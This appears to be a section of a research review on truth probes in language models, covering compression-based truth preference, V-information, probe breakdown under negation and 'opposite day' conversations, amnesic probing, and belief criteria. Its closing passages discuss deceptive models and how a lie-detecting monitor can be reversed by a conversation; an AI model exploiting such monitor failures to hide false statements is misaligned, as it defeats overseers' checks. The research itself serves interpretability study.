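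### Whether truth is cheaper to describe than error

Description length might offer a way around the label problem. If the true labelling were simpler than the alternatives, an experimenter could try several labellings and keep the one with the shortest code. The true labelling may be simpler, since correct answers follow common rules while errors can vary in many ways. A language model that compresses its training text might therefore favour correct answers even when wrong ones are equally frequent in that text.

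In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) looked for such a preference in models with 3.5 million to about 3 billion parameters. Krestnikov trained them from scratch on math problems, mostly with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. The score was the probability of the correct solution, divided by the total probability of the correct solution and every error the problem generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

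Measuring a model's preference for the truth requires counting every possible error. With ten equally likely errors, a model that reproduces frequencies might give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. Comparing the correct solution with only one error would suggest a strong preference for the truth, even though the ten errors together are as likely as the correct solution.

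A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random. It showed no preference for the truth when one false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, scoring 48.8% overall and 49.3% on problems where both solutions had the same length.

Krestnikov then varied the length of the false rule. The rule corrupted a product a·b by adding a number from a fixed table with L entries, using the remainder of a divided by L to pick the entry. With L = 1 the rule always adds the same number, and with L = 64 a model has to store 64 numbers. If models tend to learn whatever has the shorter description, the score should rise with L.

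| Errors counted, 86 million parameters | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 16 | L = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error the rule could produce | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| Only the error in the training data | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |

The first row doesn't rise. The second row does, but a model that has not learned the table spreads its probability over all the entries, so it gives any single error a low probability. Krestnikov has withdrawn an earlier claim that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the false system.

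The predictability of the errors made more difference. A model with 474 million parameters scored 54.9% when the errors in its training data were picked at random from a set of about 17, and 43.4% when a digit in the problem determined the error. Lower confidence in the correct solution could also explain the lower score, and the model still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the error determined by the digit.

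The experiments used small models trained on artificial mathematics and measured their outputs instead of probing their hidden states. Still, the results don't support the idea of finding the truth by looking for the shortest code. A misconception that follows a consistent rule may have as short a description as the truth, and a probe might need no more bits to extract it.

### Other wordings and other conversations

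V-information is an average over one dataset, whereas someone who knows a fact can usually recognise it in other words and on other occasions. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier tests of a published truth probe trained on statements without negations. On a dataset of common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements, even for versions trained on other negated sentences.

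Later results are mixed. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth probes perform worse when a statement's presentation changes superficially, across several probing methods and model families. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements generalize well to logical transformations and question answering, but it finds consistent truth directions only in capable models. Both results can hold, because generalizing to statements with "and" or "not" is a different test from generalizing to unusual formatting.

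A conversation can reverse a probe's classifications. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained linear probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. When a prompt announced an "opposite day" and gave examples of inverted answers, a probe trained on ordinary prompts scored the wrong answers as more factual. The researchers then trained new probes on both kinds of prompt. After a conversation about machine consciousness, the new probes still reversed their classifications on related questions, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences), but their classifications on general questions, such as basic science, mostly stayed the same.

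An experimenter who estimates V-information separately in each context would miss such a reversal. Suppose the 90% probe from the invented case is right only 10% of the time in a new context, with the same confidence as before. Applied unchanged, it loses 2.0 bits per statement. Retraining it in the new context reverses its weights, and it saves 0.531 bits again, so the V-information is the same in both contexts. If the dataset mixes both contexts equally, the label becomes a noisy exclusive-or of the old pattern and the context, and a linear probe that sees only those two features extracts no information about the label.

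The model may still have the fact after a reversal, just as an actor can know that a line is false while speaking it. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may be playing a role that the conversation calls for. If so, the probe was tracking what fits the role, which in ordinary prompts happens to be the truth.

### Removing the information

To find out whether a model uses a pattern, researchers have to change the pattern and observe the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final hidden states, then deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated both steps until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from what was left. As a control, the researchers deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy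 before any deletion was as high as 94% because its input in this experiment included the words it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
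| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find phrase boundaries fairly well, but deleting the information about them did no harm. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more damage than random deletion. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting the same number at random did nearly as much damage.

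The answer also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict masked words, deleting information about where phrases start and where they end reduced its accuracy by 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points more, respectively, than random deletion did. Information that makes no difference to one task may therefore matter slightly for another.

For a two-way label, one direction is enough to remove all the V-information for logistic probes. Start from the best fixed guess, which has all weights at zero and gives label 1 its overall frequency p. A small change in the weights then changes the log loss at a rate proportional to

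p(1 − p) × (average state for label 1 − average state for label 0)

If the two averages are equal, this rate is zero in every direction. Log loss is convex in the weights, so no other weights can then do better than the fixed guess, and the V-information is zero. This happens with exclusive-or, where the inputs for each label average (0.5, 0.5). If the averages differ, a small step along the difference lowers the loss. Deleting the one direction that connects the averages makes them equal and so reduces the V-information to zero, whereas Elazar and colleagues deleted 36 directions for the starts of phrases.

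*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original amnesic probing method with two that equalise the averages more directly. In two of three cases, random deletion did more damage than deletion by the original method, which would suggest that the model made no use of the property. This didn't happen with either of the newer methods, so some negative results from amnesic probing may be due to imprecise deletion.

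Even a precise linear deletion leaves nonlinear patterns that later layers can make linear again. Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse parts of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn, and probes on subsequent layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. A deletion may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore evaluates an intervention by how fully it changes the target (completeness) and how little it changes anything else (selectivity, which has a different meaning for control tasks). The paper measures both with further probes, so the result again depends on a choice of predictive family.

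Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a deletion test to a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, using prompts that told the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of 16,384 learned directions, called features. They ranked the features in two ways, by their alignment with the probe's weights and by their influence on the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings. Deleting 16 of these shared features changed 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random sets changed 1%.

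Part of this difference is built in, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the output. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap was much smaller: deleting the shared features changed 12% of the answers, and deleting the probe's own features changed 8.5%. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, with no gain in accuracy. The shared features thus affect which word the model outputs, but deleting them does not make it honest.

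Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found an even sharper separation in Pythia models of six sizes at eight stages of training. Linear probes recovered the target variable almost perfectly from training step 1,000 onwards, but adding the probe's direction to the hidden state had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. This is a narrow test, since the best direction for reading a label need not be the best for changing it. Ravulapalli and Chadha's vectors towards the true answer, for example, corrected most of a Pythia model's errors.

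A state can also affect a model's answer when probes extract little from it. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping activations at some middle-layer positions changed the model's count, although probes recovered little about the count from those positions. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the objects' positions, but swapping activations there no longer had an effect. Low V-information therefore does not prove that a model doesn't use a state.

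### What philosophers require of belief and knowledge

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a representation that works like belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence means that it is logically consistent and doesn't change when a statement is rephrased. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. Use means that the model relies on the representation, in a way appropriate to belief, to determine its output.

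V-information about truth on a suitable dataset measures accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee the other criteria, such as coherence and uniformity. A probe could give a statement a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.8, and this incoherence would lower the score only if the dataset included the negation. Probes for statements about cities and about medicines could each extract half a bit of information about truth from unrelated directions in the model's activations, which would fail the uniformity criterion.

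The use criterion makes hidden knowledge harder to establish, because it counts a representation as a belief only if it affects some output. If the model's answers always reflected what the probe finds, nothing would be hidden, so a claim of hidden knowledge needs evidence that the same state guides some other behaviour.

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that such evidence might come from changing a model's representations. For example, an experimenter could ask a model what to take for a walk in the rain and flip its representation of whether umbrellas keep people dry. If the model then stops recommending an umbrella, it was probably relying on that representation. They add that a deceptive model would need true beliefs to deceive well, so a wrong answer does not by itself show that the model makes no use of the truth.

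Behavioural tests and probes can disagree. After Sturgeon and colleagues gave the Llama model more thorough character training, it stood by the old errors in 62% of challenges and reasoned from them in 70% of follow-up questions, but the truth probe's score for these errors rose by only 0.12 on the scale from false to true. Either the probe misses part of what guides the model's reasoning, or the model was reasoning in character without the change in belief that its answers suggest.

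Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, starts from physics and asks what it means for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. In one example, a computer with a camera searches a shipping container for an object and stores its location. The light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case and leaves microscopic traces that depend on where the object is. The case may have as much mutual information with the location as the memory has, but it would be odd to say that the case knows where the object is. Flint concludes that mutual information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because it doesn't depend on whether the information is accessible and useful.

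V-information answers the part of this objection that concerns access, because a simple predictor could read the location from the computer's memory but no practical one could recover it from the traces in the case. But a photograph of the container's interior would also have high V-information, even though a photograph doesn't know anything. Requiring that the information lead to action would exclude the photograph, but it would also exclude a fact that someone knows for years and never uses. Flint rejects that definition too, in a later post, "Knowledge is not just precipitation of action".

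Baker and colleagues accept that a true representation in a usable format partly supports the claim that an animal knows something. Philosophical accounts of knowledge usually also require justification, or that the representation result from the knower's intellectual virtues. These conditions concern how the representation arose, but a probe measures only the present state. It would therefore give the same reading for a well-supported conclusion and a lucky guess if both left identical hidden states.

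### Graded access without a theory of belief

The best defence of the formal measures is that they don't need to be a theory of belief. They describe how well, or how quickly, a given class of observers can read a label from a model's internal state, and that description can be right or wrong whatever belief turns out to be. Access also comes in degrees, and a figure in bits can record an improvement too small to change a verdict from "doesn't know" to "knows".

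For some purposes, it matters only that information can be extracted. Baker and colleagues mention brain–computer interfaces, whose designers need neural activity that a decoder can translate into an intended movement, whether or not the brain uses that activity for behaviour. A monitor that detects a language model's false statements from a pattern in its internal activity could likewise be useful even if the model itself did not use that pattern.

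Researchers can also express parts of the stricter criteria in bits. To test uniformity, they can train a probe on one subject and measure how many bits it saves on another without retraining. To test use, they can measure how much the model's output probabilities change when they delete a pattern. Tiwari and colleagues measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averaged 0.16 bits for the shared features and 0.07 bits for the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe.

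A monitor has to work outside the dataset that produced its score, even if no one claims that it detects what the model believes. If it tracks popular belief, it will fail on common misconceptions, which are the errors users are least likely to notice. In a conversation that reverses the pattern it relies on, it would flag true statements instead of false ones, and users could not tell this from the original score.
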